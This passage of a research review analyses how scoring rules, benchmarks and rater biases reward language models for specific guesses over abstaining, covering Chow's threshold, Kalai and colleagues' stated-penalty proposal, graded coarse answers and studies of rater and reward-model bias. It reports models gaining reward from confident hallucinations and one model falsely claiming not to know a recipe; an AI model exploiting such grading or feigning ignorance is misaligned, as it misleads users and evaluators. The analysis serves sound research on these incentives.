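| 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 50% | abstaining never pays | abstaining never pays |

With these values, a rater who misses one error in five does more damage than the bonus does. The bonus adds to the damage, and missed errors and bonuses are likely to occur together, because a rater who cannot check a detail may still find it impressive. A developer could compensate with a harsher penalty for the errors that raters do catch. If they catch half, the penalty would have to rise from 1 point to 4.2 to bring the threshold back to 0.5. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors raters catch.

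### The thresholds in Google's dialogue scores

Google's scores for Meena and LaMDA imply thresholds of the same kind. LaMDA's ranking rule counts sensibleness three times and specificity and interestingness once each, so an "I don't know" that is sure to pass as sensible, but is neither specific nor interesting, scores 3. A guess that has probability $q$ of seeming sensible, and that will also count as specific and interesting if it does, scores $5q$ on average, so it beats "I don't know" when $q$ is above 0.6. If the guess is specific but not interesting, it scores $4q$, and $q$ has to be above 0.75.

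| Rule | Score of "I don't know" | Score of a specific, interesting guess | Needed $q$ if interesting | Needed $q$ if dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.5 | $q$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SSI | 0.33 | $q$ | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA's ranking rule | 3 | $5q$ | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Under SSI, which weighs the three labels equally, an interesting guess needs more than a one-in-three chance of seeming sensible to outscore abstaining, compared with more than an even chance under SSA. LaMDA's ranking rule requires a higher chance than either average.

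The table assumes that "I don't know" is always rated sensible, but *LaMDA* cites a figure of only 70% for GenericBot's replies. If the figure were 70% for "I don't know" alone, every threshold in the table would be multiplied by 0.7, so 0.6 would become 0.42 and a third would become 0.23.

But $q$ is the chance of *seeming* sensible, not the chance of being true. If right answers always pass and raters catch a share $d$ of the wrong ones, then

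$$q=1-(1-p)\,d$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting Racim's birth date right, and a rater relying on common sense would notice one invented date in five. Then $q$ is 0.82, which is above every threshold in the table, so all three rules favour answering even though the answer would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Choosing the best of several candidate replies, as LaMDA did, favours guessing even more. If each invented answer has a 10% chance of getting a higher score from the predictor than "I don't know", and the model generates eight such answers with independent scores, the chance that at least one beats "I don't know" is 57%. In practice the scores would be correlated, so the increase would be smaller. Still, the winning guess is the most plausible of the batch, and plausibility is a poor guide to truth on a topic the predictor has learned little about.

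### Grading answers only as right or wrong

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an error scores the same as an abstention. In Chow's terms, $c$ and the threshold are both zero.

The proof assumes that the model knows how the grading works, that its list of plausible replies is finite, and that at least one reply other than an abstention is right. Some answer on the list must then have a better than zero chance of being right, so giving it scores more on average than abstaining, which always scores zero. This holds whatever the model believes. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date, and a wrong date scores the same as abstaining.

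The five-group model would score 32 on such a benchmark if it answered only above a threshold of 0.5, and 50 if it answered everything. The benchmark therefore ranks the cautious policy lower, although the model is the same. If each error lost a point, the cautious policy would score 24 and answering everything would score 0. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so it discourages vague answers as well as abstentions.

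Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, takes real conversations with users and has a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10. Its rubric assigns a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could easily get a 3 or 4. If it does, $W$ is larger than $A$ and the threshold is below zero, so a model scores higher by giving a false answer than by abstaining, even when the grader notices the error. Of the ten, WildBench is probably also the closest to the judgements that developers collect for preference tuning, since it grades the overall quality of a reply.

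Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This adds to the problem because it has the same effect as lowering $d$.

Kalai and colleagues separately explain why a model's guesses are wrong, tracing the errors to its initial training on text. They argue that a model that generates only valid statements could also be used to test whether a statement is valid, so generating can't be easier than testing. Apart from some correction terms, the share of errors among a model's statements is at least twice its error rate on the test. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

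That estimate applies to a model before preference tuning. They point out that developers need not release a model in that state, and that a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training can therefore teach a model to abstain, and the question is whether the reward favors abstaining.

The proof shows which policy gets the highest score, but not that developers train models to follow it. Benchmarks mostly measure finished models and affect training indirectly, when a developer keeps the methods that raise the scores. Grading affects training much more directly in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where a right-or-wrong grade may be the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists reward models alongside benchmarks and leaderboards as penalising abstention.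 That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the proof, because a reward model can give "I don't know" any score, depending on what its raters preferred.

### Stating the penalty in advance

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the stated confidence threshold. This reverses Chow's rule by starting from the threshold and working out the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) Some exams have long used similar penalties, including India's JEE and NEET and older versions of the American SAT.

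Researchers had penalised errors before, usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that this forces a choice between models, because a cautious model scores best if the hidden penalty is high and a bold one if it is low. Developers are unlikely to agree on the right penalty. If the penalty is stated, one model can score best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. An evaluator can check for this by asking the same questions with different stated penalties and comparing how often the model is right and wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment "behavioral calibration". It doesn't require the model to state a probability, which would lead to odd replies such as being 1/365 certain of a date.

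They also want the penalties in the benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. They think a separate hallucination test would help less, because a model that did well on it by abstaining would still score worse on all the others.

A heavy stated penalty would also weaken the effect of a bonus for specificity. If raters give the bonus to every specific answer and catch every error, the threshold falls from $t$ to $t-b(1-t)$. With $b$ at 0.4, a 50% threshold falls to 30%, but a 90% threshold falls only to 86%. The penalty protects less when raters miss errors. If they miss half of them and score those as correct, the 90% threshold falls to 72%.

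The proposal suits questions with one short answer better than it suits conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts a biography as an error whether it contains one false claim or twenty, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for replies that hedge or ask a question back. Ordinary users do not attach a penalty to their questions, so a developer would have to pick a default threshold for them. Even with web search, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess when the search fails.

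The instruction might also fail to change the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which researchers found it hard to use prompts to change how often models trained to abstain would answer. Stated penalties might therefore have to be part of training as well as the test.

### How real training departs from the theory

Chow's rule describes a system that always chooses the option with the higher expected score. Even ideal preference tuning does not produce such a system, because it also penalises drifting away from the starting model. As a result, the model's probability of guessing rises gradually with its chance of being right instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to guess or abstain, the drift penalty has a weight of 0.5, and errors lose 1 point. After ideal training, the model will guess 60% of the time on questions where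 its guess has a 60% chance of being right, and 17% of the time where that chance is only 10%. A bonus of 0.4 points for every specific answer raises these figures to 77% and 31%.

Experiments disagree about how closely models follow a change in reward. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with TruthRL, which by default gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Coverage barely moved when they varied the reward for abstaining, whereas an ideal optimiser would have shifted its threshold for answering each time. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the abstention reward gave direct and effective control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which a bonus should push a model better than it predicts the size of the effect.

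*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of software that classifies remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. A chatbot that is overconfident about minor painters and underconfident about chemistry would need a higher threshold for painters than for chemistry. A reward that lowered a single threshold for all topics would add most of its extra errors on the topics where the model is already overconfident.

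If the bonus, the penalty and the rater's chance of catching an error are the same for every question, a lower threshold does not in itself make a model worse at telling which questions are hard. But raters surely catch more errors about famous people than about obscure ones. Suppose they catch 90% of errors about the famous and 50% about the obscure, with the same penalty of 1 and bonus of 0.4. A model with a 30% chance of being right about a famous person should abstain, since guessing would lose 0.11 points on average. With a 5% chance of being right about an obscure person, it should guess, since guessing would gain 0.26 points on average. An ideal optimiser would therefore learn to answer the question it is less likely to get right and abstain on the other. Raising the penalty to 9 would make it abstain on both, but the threshold would still be higher for the famous person (0.85) than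 for the obscure one (0.73).

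## Studies of less specific answers as an alternative to abstaining

A speaker who doesn't know the exact answer to a question often knows a rougher one. In his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice imagined two people planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend of his lives, and the other replies that it is somewhere in the South of France. Her reply is too vague to plan a visit with, but if he assumes she is being cooperative, he will infer that she didn't name a town because she lacked adequate evidence for one. He therefore learns which region his friend lives in and that she doesn't know the town.

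Psychologists who study memory call the coarseness of an answer its grain size. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their theory of how people decide whether to volunteer or withhold a memory to cover how people choose a grain size. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) then proposed a model in which people give the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. People often remember the gist of an event after they have lost the details, as *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) points out, so coarse answers are useful.

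Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that this model needed a second minimum, for informativeness, because people also care how others will receive their answer. Suppose someone is 20% sure of the year of Racim's birth, 60% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century, and wants to be at least 75% sure before answering. Only "in the nineteenth century" meets that confidence minimum, but it is too vague to meet the informativeness minimum. The person therefore has to say "I don't know" or relax one of the minimums. A reward for specificity works like a higher informativeness minimum, and if it also penalizes "I don't know", the confidence minimum is likely to be the one relaxed.

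### Retreating to a broader label

Image classifiers can make the same retreat, and there the trade-off has an exact form. Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), arranged the possible labels in a tree, so that a golden retriever is also a dog, an animal and, at the root, an "entity". Any label on the path from the true class to the root counts as right. Calling every photograph an "entity" would therefore be 100% accurate, so they also rewarded information. A right label $v$ earns

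$$r_v=\log_2 N-\log_2 n_v$$

where $N$ is the number of exact classes and $n_v$ the number that fall under $v$. A wrong label earns nothing. The system has to earn as much as possible while keeping its accuracy above a target.

It does this by adding the same bonus $\lambda$ to the reward $r_v$ of every label $v$ and choosing the label with the highest $(r_v+\lambda)\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability that the label is right. In a made-up example with 64 classes, 16 of them dog breeds, "golden retriever" is worth 6 bits, "dog" 2 and "entity" 0.

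| Bonus $\lambda$ | "Golden retriever" (40% sure) | "Dog" (95% sure) | "Entity" (100% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.4** | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | **3.8** | 2 |
| 50 | 22.4 | 49.4 | **50** |

With no bonus for being correct, the system guesses the breed. As the bonus $\lambda$ increases, it switches to "dog" and finally to the empty answer. The algorithm searches for the $\lambda$ that just meets the accuracy target.

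On photographs from 1,000 classes, a system that always named an exact class was right 41.5% of the time. With an accuracy target of 90%, Deng and colleagues' system named an exact class for 28% of the photographs, a broader class for 55%, and "entity", which amounts to abstaining, for 17%. Without the broader labels, it would have had to answer "entity" for at least 48.5% of the photographs, because 58.5% of the exact labels were wrong and the target allowed only 10% of answers to be wrong. Broader labels therefore replaced most of the abstentions that would otherwise have been needed.

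Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, combined the idea of giving less specific answers with the theory of classifiers that abstain below a confidence threshold. In their motivating example, a model reading a brain scan gives each of three malignant tumour types a probability of 33%. An ordinary abstaining classifier declines to answer, although the model is 99% sure that the tumour is malignant. Their "climbing" rule starts at the most likely exact label and moves up a tree of increasingly general labels until the combined probability passes the threshold. Because the rule follows a single path, raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

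They redefined coverage as the share of information an answer keeps, from 1 for an exact label to 0 for the root of the label hierarchy, and summarised each risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC). A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with abstaining outright, climbing to a less specific label cut the area by an average of 15% across 1,115 classifiers trained on ImageNet, and by 24% on six models that identify plant and animal species.

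### Grading answers at several levels of detail

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) studies this question in language models. Asked when a professor named Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave answers that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. Apparently the model had learned the year and added a day and month because birth dates usually include them.

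Ordinary benchmarks give no credit for "1958", so Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions, each with a list of right answers ranked from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A reply is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. If it matches the $i$-th answer, its informativeness is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $\lambda$ (unrelated to Deng's bonus) sets how quickly the score falls from 1 as answers get less specific. "I don't know" scores 0.

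They also tried producing coarser answers by having the model answer the same question several times. They then used a second prompt to get whatever the answers had in common, such as "1958" from three dates in that year, or "I don't know" if the answers shared nothing meaningful.

Google's medium-sized PaLM 2 model normally got 50% of the questions wrong. Allowing it to say "I don't know" cut that to between 35% and 37%, and so did combining its answers. With the first method, the model abstained on about 20% of questions and gave a correct but coarse answer to about 5%, compared with 7% and 20% for the second. For the larger PaLM 2 model, combining answers made the biggest difference on obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail flattened out.

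Part of that may be guesswork. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, but would rarely guess the right city. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge when it is less specific.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) puts less specific answers and abstention on one scale. It treats a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds. The set is small for an exact claim and larger for a vaguer one, while abstention corresponds to the set of all possible worlds, which rules out nothing. The method samples many answers, starts from the most common one, adds similar answers step by step, and has a model write a claim that covers the group. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often,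 because neighbouring years are easier to describe in one phrase.

### Selective Abstraction

A biography mixes facts the model knows well with facts it barely knows, so a single decision about how vague to be would suit few of them. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren and colleagues make the decision claim by claim, with a method they call Selective Abstraction:

1. The model writes a reply and splits it into short claims, each stating one fact about one subject.
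2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions, each implied by the one before. The last rung is silence.
4. It scores every rung, and the method keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
5. The model turns the surviving claims back into connected prose.

In the prompt's example of a ladder, Marie Curie's birthplace goes from Warsaw to Poland to Europe, and the ladder stops there because anything vaguer would be meaningless. The researchers checked 582 such steps by hand and found that 96% were less specific than the previous step and implied by it.

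To measure how much information survives, they turn their count of the things a claim would fit into a score from 0 to 1:

$$I=1-\frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

For a claim about a person, $N$ is the number of people in the database Wikidata, 12,352,844 at the time, and $n$ is the number who fit the description. "Alan Turing was born in London" fits 20,313 people and carries 0.39 units of information. "Born in England" fits 135,340 and carries 0.28. Suppose the model is 80% sure of London and 96% sure of England, and the threshold is 90% (the confidences are invented). Deleting the London claim would lose all 0.39 units, while replacing it with the England claim keeps 0.28, about 70%. If the threshold is 98%, the England claim fails too, and the method tries a vaguer claim or makes none.

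Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 broader questions from LongFact, which also calls for long factual replies. Risk is the share of claims that a model searching Wikipedia found no support for. The table compares the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 100, when the method makes doubtful claims less specific and when it deletes them.

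| Model | Biographies: delete | Biographies: coarsen | Reduction | LongFact: delete | LongFact: coarsen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.61% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.26% | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.81% | 32.4 | 27.9 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.22% | 15.8 | 14.0 | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.47% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 9.93% |

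Coarsening did better in all ten comparisons. Its average gain over a simpler method, which asks the model to rewrite each doubtful claim in one go, was only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, so the ladder matters less than allowing vaguer claims.

The method works only as well as the confidence scores. For gpt-oss-120b, a right claim got a higher score than a wrong one 74% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The method doesn't remove errors the model is confident about. In one example, gpt-oss-20b writes a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims are unsupported. At a threshold of 75, the method changes his birth date to "the 1890s", which is right, and the unsupported share falls to 38%. But the text still gives an exact day in August 1993 for his death, which was in January 1983.

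Telling two models how sure to be, with thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% in their prompts, produced no consistent trend towards fewer errors and less detail.

### Training a model to meet a requested level of factuality

If prompting fails, training might still teach a model to adjust. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies in which a requested share of the facts is correct. They had the model write biographies of 500 people and split each into facts. They removed the facts the model was least sure of, one at a time, until the share supported by Wikipedia reached the target. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples, each pairing a request and a target with a trimmed biography.

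The table shows how often the replies met the target for 183 new people.

| Share of facts that must be right | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone made results slightly worse. Training helped, most of all at the strictest setting (100%), but even there 76% of replies contained at least one unsupported fact. Oddly, the trained model could have met the 80% target more often by treating it as a request for 100%, because a reply with no errors meets both targets. It seems to have learned a very cautious style for the strictest request better than it learned to adjust its caution to the target.

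Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gives more information at the same level of factuality. This is harder to assess because the paper defines informativeness in one place as the number of supported facts relative to length, and in another as the number of all facts, including invented ones. The training examples only delete facts, so the model had no chance to learn that it could replace a doubtful date with "in the 1890s". The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to leave facts out, but not whether it can learn to make them less specific.

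### What an abstention count misses

When a model can give a less specific answer instead of abstaining, rewarding specificity can cause more errors without lowering the abstention rate. Suppose a model is 45% sure of an exact birth date and 80% sure of the decade. A correct date scores 1 point, a correct decade 0.5, "I don't know" 0, and any wrong answer −1. The date averages −0.1 points and the decade 0.2, so the model should give the decade. If raters then add 0.4 points for every exact date, right or wrong, the date averages 0.3 and the model should give that instead. Its chance of error rises from 20% to 55%, although it doesn't abstain in either case.

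In the PaLM 2 results, the two methods cut errors about equally, but the one that allowed "I don't know" produced nearly three times as many abstentions. The methods would also look similar under SimpleQA's grading, because its "not attempted" class includes both abstentions and coarse answers, which together make up about 25% of the replies for one method and 27% for the other. To see what training has changed, an experimenter has to grade coarse answers separately and compare their share before and after training.

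Some specificity scores don't penalise coarse answers. Under Google's SSA, "in the 1890s" would probably get full marks, because it clearly belongs to a question about a birth date. Raters penalise coarse answers when they are instructed to prefer the more specific of two replies. Goren and colleagues observe that such instructions are common in work on chatbots and also appear in work on factual questions. Scores that count supported claims, such as VERISCORE, treat "Born in the 1890s" as one supported claim, just as they would the full date. A model tuned on such a score therefore loses nothing by making a doubtful claim coarser, but loses a possible point by deleting it.

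### When a coarse answer is empty

The argument for specificity scores is that a model can always be right by giving a vague enough answer. Deng's "entity" is the extreme case, but milder ones appear in all this work. Yona and colleagues' automatically written answers include "a music label" for a question asking which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. In a sample they checked by hand, 6% of the questions had an answer like this, which anyone could give without knowing the name in the question.

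Selective Abstraction produces vague replies at high thresholds. At a threshold of 98, the Cukor biography retains 18% of its information and includes the statement that "at the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." At a threshold of 90, a user whose friend has stopped replying after an argument is told that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". A developer who removed specificity from the reward altogether would risk bringing back replies like GenericBot's.

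Goren and colleagues tested whether the coarser replies were still useful. Three runs of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared 100 of them with the original versions, without knowing which was which, and could look up facts. The majority preferred the coarser reply in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human judge agreed with the majority on 25 of the 30 pairs that both judged. For GPT-5.2, however, which had the largest gain in the table (35.61%), the coarser reply won only 3 times out of 20 and the original won 12. A habit of vagueness harms users more when the model knows more. GPT-5.2's original replies contained few errors, so coarsening mostly removed true details, and the judges preferred the replies that kept them.

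Deng and colleagues rewarded information only when a claim was true, so an empty answer and a false exact one both earn no reward. But in the dog example, that reward alone still favours naming the breed at 40% confidence. "Dog" becomes the better answer only with the extra bonus for being right, or an equivalent penalty for errors.

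## Judgement studies: what people and reward models prefer

For preference tuning to teach a model to guess, raters, or the reward model trained on their choices, must score a specific guess higher than an honest "I don't know". The published scoring rules suggest that they might. Psychologists began studying a similar question in the 1990s, with human advisers instead of chatbots.

### Narrow estimates that miss the truth

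Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right answer was 159, which only the wide estimate contained. Their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), reports that 90% of participants still judged the narrow estimate better.

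Everyone knew the right answer, so missed errors can't explain this result. Even a rater who catches every error may therefore sometimes prefer a specific wrong answer to a vague right one.

But the narrow estimate was a near miss. Its midpoint, 145, is slightly closer to 159 than the wide estimate's midpoint, 175, so anyone who read the two as a best guess plus a margin had good reason to choose it. Yaniv and Foster measure error relative to the precision the speaker claims:

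$$\frac{t-m}{g}$$

where $t$ is the true answer, $m$ the midpoint of the estimate and $g$ its width. In their model, people like an estimate less as this ratio grows in size, and also less as the estimate gets wider. The ratio is 1.4 for "140–150" and about 0.06 for "50–300", so participants accepted the larger relative error in return for an estimate 25 times as narrow.

An invented fact is often much further from the truth. The date "3 May 1901" for Racim's birth is precise to the day but wrong by 1,773 days. The United Nations result doesn't show that people would forgive an error of that size, and a wrong name may never count as a near miss. The range "50–300" also isn't quite the same as "I don't know", since it is presented as an answer.

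In real conversations, the listener usually doesn't know the truth yet. Yaniv and Foster point out that people reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but can reward accuracy only once the truth comes out. A contractor who rates a chatbot's reply rewards it immediately and may never learn whether it was true.

Precise wording can also make a claim more believable without adding any information. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that when the same quantity was expressed in finer units, consumers considered the estimate more precise and had more confidence in it. A rater may likewise take an exact day and month as a sign that the model knows its subject.

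People who give estimates seem to have adapted to such listeners. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. The typical person would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges people gave were not significantly wider than those from another group, who were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. But people could still tell which questions were hard, because they gave wider ranges when their errors were larger (the average correlation was 0.76).

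### Confident wording and missed errors

The main studies of feedback on language models' replies date from 2023 and 2024, so their findings about particular models are out of date. They are still useful for identifying the kinds of bias that can enter a preference signal.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of five models. One instruction asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive replies, and another for "cautious, defensive and uncertain" ones. The models wrote 1,500 how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions, including versions with simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table leaves out replies that refused the request.

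| Tone | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive replies, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. If the crowd workers flagged only real errors, the last column is roughly the share they caught, and they caught at least half only in the cautious replies. When a rater catches fewer than half of all errors and the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

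These shares are rough. The 300 texts covered five versions of the instructions, so the 12.5% probably represents fewer than ten replies. But the gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is much larger than sampling error could easily explain, at least for the ordinary and assertive replies.

Raters' overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which caused which. This is harder to work out because they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" a reply was, and a good reply is likely to be persuasive.

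### Do raters punish refusals more than errors?

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts from four models and human writers. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors and refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

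The requests were for things like a summary of an article already in the prompt, so a model that declined was being unhelpful and a low score was fair. The low scores therefore aren't direct evidence that raters prefer a wrong answer to an abstention.

The experiment on tone has a similar problem. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, but some of the claimed ignorance was false. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model gave a recipe under ordinary instructions. Under the cautious instruction, it claimed not to know much about sloe gin and offered to explain how to make regular gin. A rater who prefers the recipe is therefore not penalising an honest admission of ignorance.

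The low weight on factual errors may also be partly a statistical artefact. Crowd workers agreed well about which replies were refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about which contained factual errors (0.64). Noisy labels tend to shrink a regression weight, so the regression may understate how much raters cared about false claims. But raters could not mark down false claims they failed to notice, so training on their scores would not penalise those claims either.

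### From a small bias in the data to a large one in the reward

A reward model can exaggerate a slight preference among raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the datasets behind an open reward model for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps". These appeared in 4.47% of the texts annotators preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

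Annotators also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases like "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. The hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, since writers hedge more when they know less.

The reward model showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues gave it 183 questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply that stopped before naming the city, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening would beat an uncertain one in 99.7% of comparisons. It is unusual to score a reply that stops before the answer, so the exact gap may not carry over to complete replies.

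Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence changes how two models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, score complete replies. They took replies from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, and added a line giving the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each reply had a random confidence from 7 to 10, and an otherwise identical copy had one from 0 to 3. Both models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher.

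The models were right to prefer high stated confidence on the better replies, but they also preferred it on the worse ones. When Leng and colleagues added a line stating high confidence to the worse reply and a line stating low confidence to the better one, the models picked the worse reply substantially more often than they had without those lines.

This experiment isolates stated confidence better than the others because the copies were identical. It doesn't test abstention, though. A reply that ends with "Confidence: 2" still answers the question, and a "worse" reply in RewardBench isn't necessarily false.

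### Length, and what it stands in for

The same exaggeration appears with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets and trained reward models on them. The correlations below are between length and reward among eight replies to the same prompt. The last column shows how much of the reward gained in later training remained among replies of similar length.

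| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer reply preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack, technical answers | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Replies generated to be better or worse | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

Human raters chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than chance, yet length predicted the reward model's score well. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to how the reward models learned. The models' confidence remained low on most pairs, and their confident predictions usually favoured the longer reply, even when that was wrong.

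Training with a reward for length alone worked nearly as well as training with the learned reward. Language model judges preferred the length-trained model's WebGPT replies to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues also tried picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model. These were even longer but won only 48% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. The researchers suggest that training for length also taught the model to be more descriptive, so the judges may have been responding to detail.

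Balancing the data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. It removed the correlation for the technical answers. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model wrote shorter replies, which judges preferred to the standard ones 57% of the time. With WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. With RLCD, most of the correlation remained.

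Length bias matters little for short factual questions, since "3 May 1901" is about as short as "I don't know", but it does matter when the alternative to abstaining is a page of biography. A model could probably avoid part of the penalty for a short reply by explaining what it does know and where the user could find the rest.

### Which property each study isolates

Replies that sound confident are often longer, more detailed and more specific. For each of these properties, the table lists the closest test in these studies.

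| Property | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Singhal and colleagues: balanced data and a reward for length alone | Longer replies usually contain more detail |
| Detail | Only a hint, from the longest-of-eight comparison | Nobody counted or varied the number of claims |
| Confidence of tone | Leng and colleagues: identical replies with different stated confidence | A number at the end may not work like ordinary wording |
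| Specificity | Zhang and Schwarz: the same quantity in finer units | The finer wording rules out no additional answers |
| Interestingness | None | |

Yaniv and Foster also varied specificity, but accuracy changed with it, as their research question required. Hosking and colleagues' cautious replies tended to be shorter than the others and to make fewer factual claims, so the study doesn't show that tone alone caused their low ratings.

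To isolate the effect of interestingness, a study would need pairs of false claims that are equally specific, long and confident, with one dull and the other surprising. Without such a test, the claim that raters forgive errors in interesting replies is a reasonable guess based on examples like LaMDA's remark about Miró.

### "I don't know" against a wrong answer

Raters in the experiments above never had to choose between "I don't know" and a specific wrong answer. Two papers from 2026 do rank these responses, but they use their own rules rather than measured preferences.

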